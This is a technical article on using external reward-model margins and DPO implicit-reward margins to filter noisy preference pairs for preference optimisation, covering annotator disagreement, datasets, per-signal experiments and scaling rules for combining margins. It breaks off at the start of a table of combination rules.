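# Combining several reward signals to filter preference pairs for preference optimisation

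## Preference pairs, reward margins and label noise

Large language models first learn to predict text from a very large corpus, then learn to follow instructions from examples of good answers. Preference optimisation comes next and trains the model on comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the better one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to earn high scores from it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model (the policy) directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

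Many preference labels are wrong or close to arbitrary, and a dataset may hold sixty thousand of them, too many to recheck by hand. One remedy is to score both responses in each pair with several automatic quality measures and train only on the pairs whose labels those measures support.

### What a pair is and who labels it

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, where $w$ and $l$ stand for winner and loser. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a hard example in which the prompt is a Reddit post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary covers more of the post but misstates her doubts, while the other is accurate but leaves out most of what she wrote. Four labellers chose the fuller summary and three chose the accurate one. If a dataset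 keeps only the majority vote, it records the fuller summary as the chosen response but not that the vote was close.

Human labelling varies a lot between projects. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the post, and then collected a confidence rating on a nine-point scale, usually from one labeller per pair. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers converse freely with a model, showed them two candidate replies at each turn and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. In the conversations meant to provoke harm, the workers picked the more harmful reply, so training should make the picked reply less likely. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest strength of preference and weighted the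 rest equally.

A judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade answers, costs much less. For the UltraFeedback dataset, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 score responses from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the grading consistent, they gave it a written standard for each score, showed it all four responses to a prompt at once and asked for a rationale. Another method is to sample several responses to a prompt, score them with a reward model, and take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The label is then just the sign of the difference between two scores from one model.

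### Reward margins

Suppose every response has a numerical reward $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing. A filter therefore works with the reward margin, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

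An external reward model is a network fitted to labelled pairs by maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of the labels. Bai and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry formula converts reward margins into accurate probabilities. On held-out data, models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were right about as often as the formula predicts at each margin, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

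The second kind of margin comes out of the derivation of DPO. RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and the constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The problem has an exact solution,

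$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

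The awkward term depends on the prompt only. Both responses of a pair answer the same prompt, so the term is identical in both rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Now let the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, take the place of $\pi^*$, and write $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log ratio of a response. The margin is then $\beta$ times the difference of two log ratios, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns it into the DPO loss for one pair:

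$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big).$$

Any preference-trained model, together with its reference, can therefore score responses using the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) includes $\beta$, while *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) omits it. The order of the pairs is the same either way, but a threshold tuned for one version is wrong for the other.

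An invented pair shows both calculations. The log-probabilities are sums over all the tokens (word pieces) of a response.

| | External reward | Log-probability, trained model | Log-probability, reference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 4.1 | −42.0 | −45.0 | 3.0 |
| Rejected | 2.6 | −38.5 | −37.5 | −1.0 |
| Margin | 1.5 | | | 4.0 |

The external margin of 1.5 corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 82% that the label is right. The implicit margin is 4.0 before scaling. Multiplying it by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. Both models assign the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. The implicit margin is still positive because it measures only the change from preference training, which raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one.

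### Three defects

Label noise consists of reversed labels, where the worse response is marked as chosen, and near ties, where neither response is really better and the label is essentially random. A correctly labelled pair can still be useless if the model already ranks the chosen response higher by a wide margin.

These defects affect DPO in different ways because of how its gradient weights each pair. The weight is $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the policy's implicit margin, including $\beta$. At a margin of zero the weight is 0.5. At $m = 6$ it is about 0.002, so the pair contributes almost nothing, and at $m = -6$ it is above 0.99. Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as important because it concentrates training on pairs that the policy gets wrong. When a label is reversed, the weighting does harm, because a policy that strongly favours the better response is pushed towards the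 worse one at nearly full strength.

Qi and colleagues conclude from the same formula that training on pairs with a large positive implicit margin is wasteful. At the start of DPO, the policy is identical to its reference, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Qi and colleagues measure the margin on another model that has already had preference training. A large margin on that model predicts that the new policy will learn the pair quickly, but the prediction may be wrong for a smaller or weaker policy. Small margins are also ambiguous, since the pair may be a near tie or may contain a real difference that the scoring model has not learned to detect.

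### How often annotators disagree

In the summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers picked the same summary 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Unskilled labellers are not the main reason for the disagreement, since on one subset labellers matched the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers matched each other only 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best on the easiest, and researchers who had discussed the comparisons reached about 95%.

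Other projects found similar or lower agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77.3% in a separate group. Bai and colleagues, who did not select crowdworkers for agreement, found about 63% agreement between the workers and Anthropic's researchers. Agreement also depends on how the task is worded. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately.

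The error rate implied by 72% agreement depends on how labellers err. If every pair had a right answer and labellers erred independently and equally often, each would be right about 83% of the time ($0.83^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.72$). If labellers were instead always right on clear pairs and guessed on ties, 56% of pairs would have to be ties. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have raised agreement if all the disagreement came from guesses on ties, whereas independent errors would have led to a rise to about 78%. The calculation is crude and a mixture would also fit, but a good part of the noise in the labels for these summaries seems to come from labellers misjudging real differences.

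*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) suggests that annotators disagree more often about whether two responses are tied than about which is better. Two groups, one of trained experts and one hired from the general public, judged 209 pairs as better, same or worse. They agreed on 70% and gave opposite verdicts on 4.5% (about nine pairs). In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie where the other saw a difference. The sample is small, and it included mathematics and logic, where there is usually a right answer and reversals should be rare.

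Some annotators disagree because their preferences differ, not because of error or indifference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets and found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of those pairs, differing tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements respectively, and errors in the responses to only 14% and 24%. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The label of such a pair depends on who annotated it, but standard reward models gave these pairs margins much like those of pairs on which everyone agreed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that some annotations express a preference at all. In their data, which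 were ratings of harm rather than choices between two responses, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

Most public datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels can only be checked automatically. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The remaining pairs reflect both wrong labels and reward model errors, in unknown proportions.

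Stiennon and colleagues tried filtering the labels they used to train a reward model, and it did not help. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than confident ones did, but removing them made it worse, and excluding workers with poor agreement brought no gain. These filters used the labellers' confidence and track record, not reward margins, and the study trained a reward model. Still, a noisy label can carry information, so a filter is worthwhile only if it removes more harm than information.

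### Datasets and benchmarks

Experiments on filtering return to a handful of datasets. The sizes below are those of the training sets in Deng and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Source of the labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Summaries of Reddit posts | Trained labellers | 92,858 |
| Anthropic HH | Conversations with an assistant, helpful and harmless | Crowdworkers | 86,372 |
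| UltraFeedback | Mixed instructions, responses from 17 models | GPT-4 scores | 61,135 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback prompts, responses from a Llama model | PairRM reward model | 59,876 |
| Mistral-UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback prompts, responses from a Mistral model | PairRM reward model | 59,720 |

For TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), Stiennon and colleagues kept posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length. Cui and colleagues started UltraFeedback with 63,967 instructions and drew four of their 17 models at random to answer each one. The Llama and Mistral versions, which Deng and colleagues take from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), contain on-policy data, meaning responses from the model to be trained. That model answers each prompt five times, and the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers form the pair. Meng, Xia and Chen also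 tried a stronger reward model for the ranking and report significantly better results, so the choice of scorer matters even before filtering.

These experiments usually measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Deng and colleagues draw 400 test prompts each from TL;DR and HH. They ask GPT-4 which TL;DR summary better covers the important points and which HH reply is more helpful or harmless. For models trained on UltraFeedback, they use AlpacaEval, a set of 805 questions. Its first version takes its reference answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the same questions but takes its reference answers from GPT-4-1106-preview, a much stronger model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wins about 23% of the AlpacaEval 2.0 comparisons before any further preference training. With 805 questions,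 a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often one judge model prefers a system's single-turn chat answers to those of a fixed competitor. Judge models tend to favour long answers, so papers also report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for that bias. Neither figure directly measures factual accuracy or safety.

### The selection problem

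Let a dataset hold $N$ pairs, and let $K$ signals, external or implicit, each give every pair a margin:

$$m_i^{(k)} = r_k(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r_k(x_i, y_{l,i}), \qquad i = 1,\dots,N, \quad k = 1,\dots,K.$$

The result is a table of $N$ rows and $K$ columns. A combination rule turns each row into one score or verdict, and the filter keeps the pairs that qualify. The retention rate is the fraction of the $N$ pairs that the filter keeps. For UltraFeedback, using two signals and a retention rate of 10% means computing 122,270 margins to keep about 6,100 pairs. No column holds the true quality of a label, so a chosen subset has to be tested indirectly, by training a policy on it and comparing that policy with one trained on all $N$ pairs and one trained on a random subset of the same size.

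## Choosing and computing the reward signals

The simplest useful table of margins has two columns, one from an external reward model and one from an implicit reward. The external model is trained on comparisons collected elsewhere. The implicit reward, in the form Deng and colleagues use, comes from a small model trained on a sample of the dataset it then scores, so it largely reflects that dataset's labelling habits. If labels throughout the dataset favour padded answers, an external model can reveal the problem, provided it does not share the bias. The small model would learn the bias from its sample and could only identify labels that go against the general pattern.

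### External reward models

Most people start from a leaderboard to choose a reward model. RewardBench ranks reward models by the share of test pairs in which they give the known better answer the higher score. Deng and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, then the best model of its size on the leaderboard.

Reward models with similar total accuracy can differ widely on particular kinds of question. Qi and colleagues trained one reward model on the whole Skywork preference dataset and another on a selected tenth of it. On RewardBench, the first scored 78.1% overall and the second 75.9%. The first did much better on the reasoning questions (83.5% against 61.4%) but worse on the harder chat questions (68.9% against 77.9%). For filtering a mathematics dataset, the relevant figure is therefore the reasoning score, not the total.

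The reward model must also differ from the one that produced the labels. PairRM labelled the Llama and Mistral versions of UltraFeedback, so a filter that used PairRM again would find a positive margin on every pair and reject none as reversed. A reward model trained on the dataset it scores has a milder form of this problem, because it may have memorised some of the wrong labels.

The reward model scores each response separately, taking as input the prompt and the response in the chat format used in its training. Deng and colleagues report that four A100 GPUs scored 100,000 responses in about two hours. At that rate, scoring the 122,270 responses in UltraFeedback would take about two and a half hours, compared with nine hours to train an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model on the full dataset with the same number of GPUs.

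The resulting margins rarely translate into realistic probabilities. Deng and colleagues plot the external margins for UltraFeedback on an axis from −80 to 80, although most lie near zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of −20 would mean that the label had about one chance in 500 million of being right. No reward model is reliable enough to justify that much confidence, so these margins are safer for ordering pairs than for estimating how many labels are wrong.

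### The implicit reward from a small model

Implicit margins are all zero until a model has gone through preference training. Deng and colleagues train a small one for the purpose:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on ordinary instruction data, and keep a frozen copy as the reference. Deng and colleagues use Llama-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters.
2. Draw 2,000 pairs at random from the preference dataset and train the small model on them with DPO. For DPO in general, the paper uses two passes over the data, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $\beta = 0.1$ (0.5 for TL;DR).
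3. For every pair in the full dataset, compute the log-probability of both responses under the trained model and under the reference, and work out the unscaled implicit margin from the four figures.

DPO has already widened the small model's margins on its 2,000 training pairs, so they will tend to rank too high against the other pairs. They make up only 3.3% of UltraFeedback, but a filter that keeps 10% could select a disproportionate number of them. Two fixes are to rank them separately or to score them with a second small model trained on a different sample.

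The small model reduces the compute needed for both training and scoring. Scoring each pair takes four forward passes, because both responses go through two models. The compute for a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If one unit is a pass through a billion parameters, four passes at 3B take 12 units. The external model takes 16 units (two passes at 8B), and using an 8B target model as its own scorer would take 32. The margins can also be reused for several target models.

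Qi and colleagues skip the training step by scoring the pairs with a publicly available DPO-trained Llama 3 model and its pre-DPO checkpoint. On the Skywork dataset of 77,000 pairs, scoring, selection and DPO on the best tenth took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for DPO on the full dataset. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, DPO took about 13 of those 83 minutes, and scoring with 8B models took nearly all the rest. Training on a tenth of the pairs therefore saves much less than nine-tenths of the time in a single run, though the saving grows if several runs use the same scores.

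### Length

Like the log-probabilities behind it, the log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$h(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it. A longer response has more terms in the sum, so its total can be further from zero in either direction. Suppose preference training raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02. A 100-token response would then have a log ratio of 2, and a 500-token response a log ratio of 10. If the longer response is the chosen one, the margin is 8, even though every token's log-probability rose by the same amount. If training instead lowered every log-probability by 0.02, the same pair would have a margin of −8.

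Qi and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, dividing each log ratio by the number of tokens. They selected a tenth of the Skywork pairs by raw margins and another tenth by length-normalised margins, then trained a reward model on each. Raw margins gave 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 74.2% for normalised margins. Taking the longest tenth of the pairs gave 73.0%, and a random tenth 71.9%, so length alone accounts for a little over a quarter of the raw margins' gain over random choice. Qi and colleagues suggest that longer responses contain more to learn from, and that normalising favours short responses with a few unusual tokens.

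This result applies to a filter that keeps the smallest margins, as Qi and colleagues recommend. A filter that keeps the largest margins is more sensitive to length, because a large difference in response length can be enough to put a pair at the top of the ranking. Normalising takes no extra forward passes, so it makes sense to compute both the normalised and unnormalised margins and inspect the pairs whose rank changes most.

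### Large margins on tied pairs

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a large implicit margin, which suggests that one response is clearly better, appears when neither is. A translation model produced 32 English versions of each Chinese sentence, and BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one, ranked them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as chosen. The researchers then trained models in several ways and computed implicit margins, including the factor $\beta$, on 3,980 clear and 3,980 tied held-out pairs. The table gives the means and standard deviations for $\beta = 0.1$.

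| Training | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Tie-aware variant (Rao-Kupper) on both | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

After DPO on clear pairs only, individual ties have margins as extreme as those of clear pairs, but the average margin on ties is close to zero because large positive and negative margins cancel out. One rule that Chen and colleagues use to recognise ties is equivalent to checking whether the margin lies between −1.39 and 1.39, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability between 20% and 80%. Only 46.3% of the ties fell in that range. If the rest split about evenly between the two sides, roughly a quarter of all ties would pass a filter that required 80% confidence in the label.

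In theory this should not happen. If people prefer the chosen response with probability $\gamma$, the ideal DPO policy has a margin of $\log(\gamma/(1-\gamma))$, which is zero for a tie. But when every training pair has a clear winner, $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the ideal margin is very large, so training widens margins for as long as it runs, and no training example keeps any margin near zero.

Adding ties to ordinary DPO shrinks the margins on both clear pairs and ties but does not separate the two any better. Their means are about 0.6 standard deviations apart in the first row of the table and 0.5 in the second. Smaller margins do not help a filter that keeps the top tenth of pairs by rank. The tie-aware variant, which replaces the Bradley-Terry model with a 1967 extension that assigns a probability to ties, raises the separation to about 0.9, but it needs pairs already marked as ties.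 Deng and colleagues train their small model on a random sample that contains ties at their natural rate, so it probably behaves more like the second row. Training it only on clear pairs would make it behave more like the first.

These ties were generated automatically for translation data, and BLEURT makes errors, so the size of the effect may differ for chat data. Chen and colleagues point out that no substantial preference dataset included ties marked by people.

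A small implicit margin indicates a tie more reliably than a large one indicates a clear preference. For TL;DR, Chen and colleagues trained a model with DPO on the full dataset and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie. They then swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all these pairs and trained again. The win rate on 256 test summaries went from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference well within sampling error, so the labels on those pairs were evidently close to arbitrary. However, the scoring model had trained on the same pairs, so the test does not cover unseen data.

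Overtraining makes large margins even less trustworthy. Deng and colleagues describe a run on a Mistral model with $\beta = 0.01$ in which the log-probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from about −600 to −4,600. The implicit margin is therefore about 3,000 before scaling by $\beta$ and 30 after, which gives a preference probability of almost 1 under the Bradley-Terry formula. By then the model sometimes produced garbled text. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data avoided the collapse, and the same precautions suit a model used only for scoring.

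### Correlations between signals

Deng and colleagues compared the signals in scatter plots with one point per pair. On UltraFeedback, the external margins from Skywork and the implicit margins from the 3B model barely correlate. Pairs with a large positive implicit margin have external margins of every size, including strongly negative ones, and vice versa. The plots for TL;DR, HH and the Llama and Mistral versions of UltraFeedback show the same pattern. But implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model correlate strongly on UltraFeedback, TL;DR and HH. The paper gives no correlation coefficients.

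Two signals may correlate weakly because they measure different aspects of quality, in which case a filter benefits from having both, or because one of them is mostly noise, in which case adding it makes the filter worse. A scatter plot alone cannot distinguish these cases, so each signal has to be tested separately. Deng and colleagues interpret the divergence as a sign of distinct preference patterns, and their tests partly support this interpretation.

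The two small models correlate strongly, so a 1B model gives much the same ranking as a 3B model with a third of the computation. A second small model therefore adds little to a filter that already has one, because the two are likely to make the same mistakes. Both models come from the Llama 3.2 family, so the plots don't show how well the ranking carries over to a scorer from another family. Qi and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. They selected a tenth of the Skywork pairs with scorers from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Tulu 3 families and trained a reward model on each selection. These reward models reached 75.9%, 74.9% and 75.0% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth. Qi and colleagues infer that different scorers rank the pairs in much the same order, though different subsets of similar value could also produce similar accuracy.

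Two external reward models can also disagree. In another plot, Deng and colleagues rescored pairs of responses that a model had generated during training. One reward model had picked the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to form each pair, and the rescoring used a second reward model with similar standing on RewardBench. Many of the pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores. Some of this is expected, because a noisy scorer that picks the most extreme of several responses partly picks its own errors, and any other scorer will then give a smaller margin. Randomly chosen pairs would probably show closer agreement.

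### Results for each signal alone

Deng and colleagues tested each signal separately, using only its margin to choose 2,000 pairs and training a 3B model on them with DPO. GPT-4 judged the model's answers. After discarding outliers with extreme margins, they took the pairs with the most positive margins, the pairs with the most negative margins, or a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1. The first version of their paper also reports the model's scores before DPO. The win rates below are percentages, measured against the dataset's chosen responses for TL;DR and HH, and against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval for UltraFeedback.

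| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.00 | 70.25 | 61.49 |
| Random 2,000 | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
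| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

The external and implicit margins both beat random choice on UltraFeedback by seven to eight points. On TL;DR, the external margin does best by far and the implicit margin does worse than random choice. On HH, the results are reversed. Neither signal is safe to use alone, and the RewardBench ranking would not have predicted which signal fails on which dataset.

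Deng and colleagues attribute the external model's weakness on HH to conversations and preferences that differ from those in its training data. Training on the pairs it rated highest gave a win rate only two points below random selection, which is less than the standard error of about 2.6 points for a difference between two win rates on 400 prompts. The pairs it rated lowest are better evidence. If the external model had recognised bad labels in HH, training on those pairs should have damaged the policy, as it did on the other two datasets. Instead the policy finished at 69.75%, almost exactly where it started, whereas the same test with implicit margins took it down to 32.00%. The small model had learned something about the crowdworkers' preferences from 2,000 examples that the much larger Skywork model had not.

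The pairs near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, whichever signal picked them. Training on them still improved the policy every time, so they are not harmful, at least in these amounts.

Deng and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no preference training. The instruction-following difficulty score compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt, which measures how closely the two are related. Selecting the pairs with the most positive difference in this score gave win rates of 1.75% on TL;DR and 11.25% on HH, far below the starting model. The most negative pairs did best on TL;DR, at 55.25%, and the pairs near zero did best on HH, at 90.00%. Because such a score has no fixed relation to preference, adding it to a filter without testing it first could cancel the benefit of the other signals.

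### Generalisation of the implicit reward

The small model trains on 2,000 pairs, 2–3% of each dataset, and then scores the whole dataset, so the method depends on what it learns generalising to tens of thousands of other pairs. It does generalise for the pairs with the most negative margins. Training on them left the policy well below its starting point on all three datasets, and no other signal was as consistent.

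The most positive margins generalise less reliably. On TL;DR, the pairs with the highest implicit margins gave 30.75%, compared with 43.00% for pairs near zero, and did no better than the starting model. The scorer had trained on TL;DR, so unfamiliar data cannot be the reason. Deng and colleagues do not explain the result. The highest margins, about 2% of the dataset, may reflect differences in length and misplaced confidence more than the quality of the summaries. HH and UltraFeedback show no such reversal, and a single training run on one dataset is weak evidence for any explanation. Still, the result suggests that a negative implicit margin is a good reason to reject a pair, while a very high one is a weak reason to keep it.

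A ready-made scorer, such as the Llama 3 models that Qi and colleagues use, may have been trained on preferences that follow different standards from the dataset's. In that case, it has the same weakness on unfamiliar data as an external reward model, as well as the length and overconfidence effects of an implicit one. Training a small model on a sample of the dataset removes the mismatch and takes modest compute.

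### Inspecting the margins before combining them

Spending a few hours inspecting the margin table can prevent a bad combination. The first step is to plot each column separately. Deng and colleagues found that the margins on all three datasets cluster around zero under both signals, with long tails on either side. Pairs in the far tails are worth reading, since an extreme margin often has a trivial cause such as an empty or truncated response. The next step is to plot each margin against the difference in length between the two responses. A strong slope means the signal is partly measuring length.

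The next step is to make a scatter plot of one signal against the other and compute a correlation coefficient. A rank correlation is the better choice here because it uses only the order of the pairs, so outliers and the difference in scale between the signals do not affect it. Counting how often the two signals have the same sign is also useful. The table below uses invented numbers for a dataset in which 75% of the external margins and 70% of the implicit margins are positive.

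| | Share observed | Share if the signals were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 58% | 52.5% |
| Only external positive | 17% | 22.5% |
| Only implicit positive | 12% | 17.5% |
| Both negative | 13% | 7.5% |

The signals agree on 71% of the pairs, compared with the 60% expected from two unrelated signals with the same shares of positive margins. The excess may come from real label quality or from a shared bias, such as one towards longer responses. Shared errors weaken any combination of the signals. Repeating the count on pairs whose responses are about equally long helps to distinguish label quality from length bias.

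The last step is to read a sample of perhaps 50 pairs from each group, with the labels hidden, and decide which response is better. The two groups in which the signals disagree are the most informative. If the reader's choices match the external model's in most of those pairs, the implicit margins are adding mainly noise on this dataset. The reverse result would be evidence against the external model. If a dataset mixes kinds of task, as HH does with helpfulness and harmlessness, each kind needs its own sample, because a signal that works on one may fail on the other, and the overall figures would not show this.

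## Rules for combining several margins into one decision

A combination rule consists of a scale for the margins and a formula that combines them. The scale matters as much as the formula. The Bayesian product rule that Deng and colleagues use ranks pairs exactly as a plain sum does on one scale, but quite differently on another. The worked examples below use invented margins, and their results are calculated directly from the formulas rather than taken from the papers.

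### Putting the margins on one scale

Reward margins have no common unit. The spread of an external model's margins depends on how that model was trained, and the implicit margin is ten times smaller if it includes the factor $\beta = 0.1$. If the external margins have a standard deviation of 10, the implicit ones have a standard deviation of 2, and the two are uncorrelated, their sum has a correlation of 0.98 with the external margin and only 0.20 with the implicit one. Filtering on the sum is then close to filtering on the external margin alone.

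Taking the smaller of the two raw margins has the opposite fault. If both are normally distributed around zero, the implicit margin is smaller in about 87% of the pairs where both are positive, so it largely determines the ranking of the pairs a filter would want to keep.

Deng and colleagues' simplest rule, DM-ADD, adds raw margins. This does little harm on UltraFeedback because the two margins have similar scales, with both axes of their scatter plot running from about −40 to 60. Another reward model could easily produce margins five times larger or smaller, and the same sum would then weight the signals very differently.

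Standardising the margins before combining them usually means subtracting each signal's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The subtraction can cause problems because a zero margin means that the signal scores both responses equally, and subtracting the mean moves that zero point. If the mean margin is 3 and the standard deviation is 5, a margin of 1 becomes −0.4, so weak agreement with the label looks like disagreement. This does no harm in a sum, because every pair's score shifts by the same amount. It does change the outcome of a minimum or a test of signs, so for those rules it is better to divide by the standard deviation without subtracting the mean.

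The standard deviation is also sensitive to the long tails that reward margins tend to have. Adding ten margins of 80 to a thousand margins with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 raises the standard deviation to about 9.4, which nearly halves that signal's weight in a sum. The same ten margins barely change the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

Converting margins to ranks removes the problem of outliers. Each margin becomes the share of pairs that it exceeds, so a pair at the 90th percentile of one signal and the 50th of the other ties with a pair at the 70th percentile of both. However, ranks discard the distances between margins. If half the margins in a dataset lie between −1 and 1, ranking spreads those near ties over half of the scale, so differences that are mostly noise count as much as real ones. Ranks also hide the sign of a margin.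 If 75% of the margins are positive, the signal still favours the label of a pair at the 30th percentile.

A calibrated probability keeps the sign and makes the units comparable in a stronger sense. Someone rereads a few hundred pairs, records whether each label is right, and fits a curve from margin to the probability that the label is right. The curve can be logistic, $p = \sigma(am + b)$, with a slope and an offset for each signal, or it can come from isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Learning Symmetric Multi-view Probabilistic Clustering*, describe isotonic regression as the simple option for the closely related problem of estimating whether two items belong to the same class from several sets of features. They fit it to labels guessed by a clustering algorithm, and point out that the result is only as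 good as the guesses. The same warning applies if one reward model supplies the judgements of which labels are right for calibrating another.

Isotonic regression can produce overconfident probabilities at the extremes. If the 20 checked pairs with the highest margins all have correct labels, the fitted probability there is exactly 1, although 20 successes are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%. Limiting every fitted probability to a range such as 0.02 to 0.98 prevents a small sample from producing a probability of 0 or 1.

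Liu and colleagues also use a consistency condition that can check a combination rule. Among all pairs to which the first signal gives a probability of 0.8, 80% of the labels are correct if that probability is accurate. The combined probabilities of these pairs should therefore also average 0.8, with the second signal raising some and lowering others. The check needs no further labels once the first signal is calibrated. It would detect a second signal that merely duplicates the first, because the Bayesian product would then give every pair in the group 0.94. Their method also requires the second signal's own probabilities to average 0.8 within the group, but this is too strong in general. A second signal that carries no information would give every pair the overall rate of correct labels and still be calibrated.

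The rescaling that Deng and colleagues use with the Bayesian product is simpler than any calibration. It chooses a lower clip $M_1$ and an upper clip $M_2$, moves every margin outside that range to the nearer end, and maps the range linearly onto the numbers from 0 to 1:

$$p(m) = \frac{\min(\max(m, M_1), M_2) - M_1}{M_2 - M_1}.$$

The result does not estimate how often a label is right, although they call it a probability. With clips at −2 and 38, a margin of zero gives 0.05 and a margin of 18 gives 0.5, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.5 at a margin of zero.

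### Scores and tests

For each pair, $m_k$ is the raw margin from signal $k$, $z_k$ is that margin on a common scale, and $p_k$ is that margin expressed as a value between 0 and 1. The table lists the main rules.

| Rule | Score or test for one pair | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
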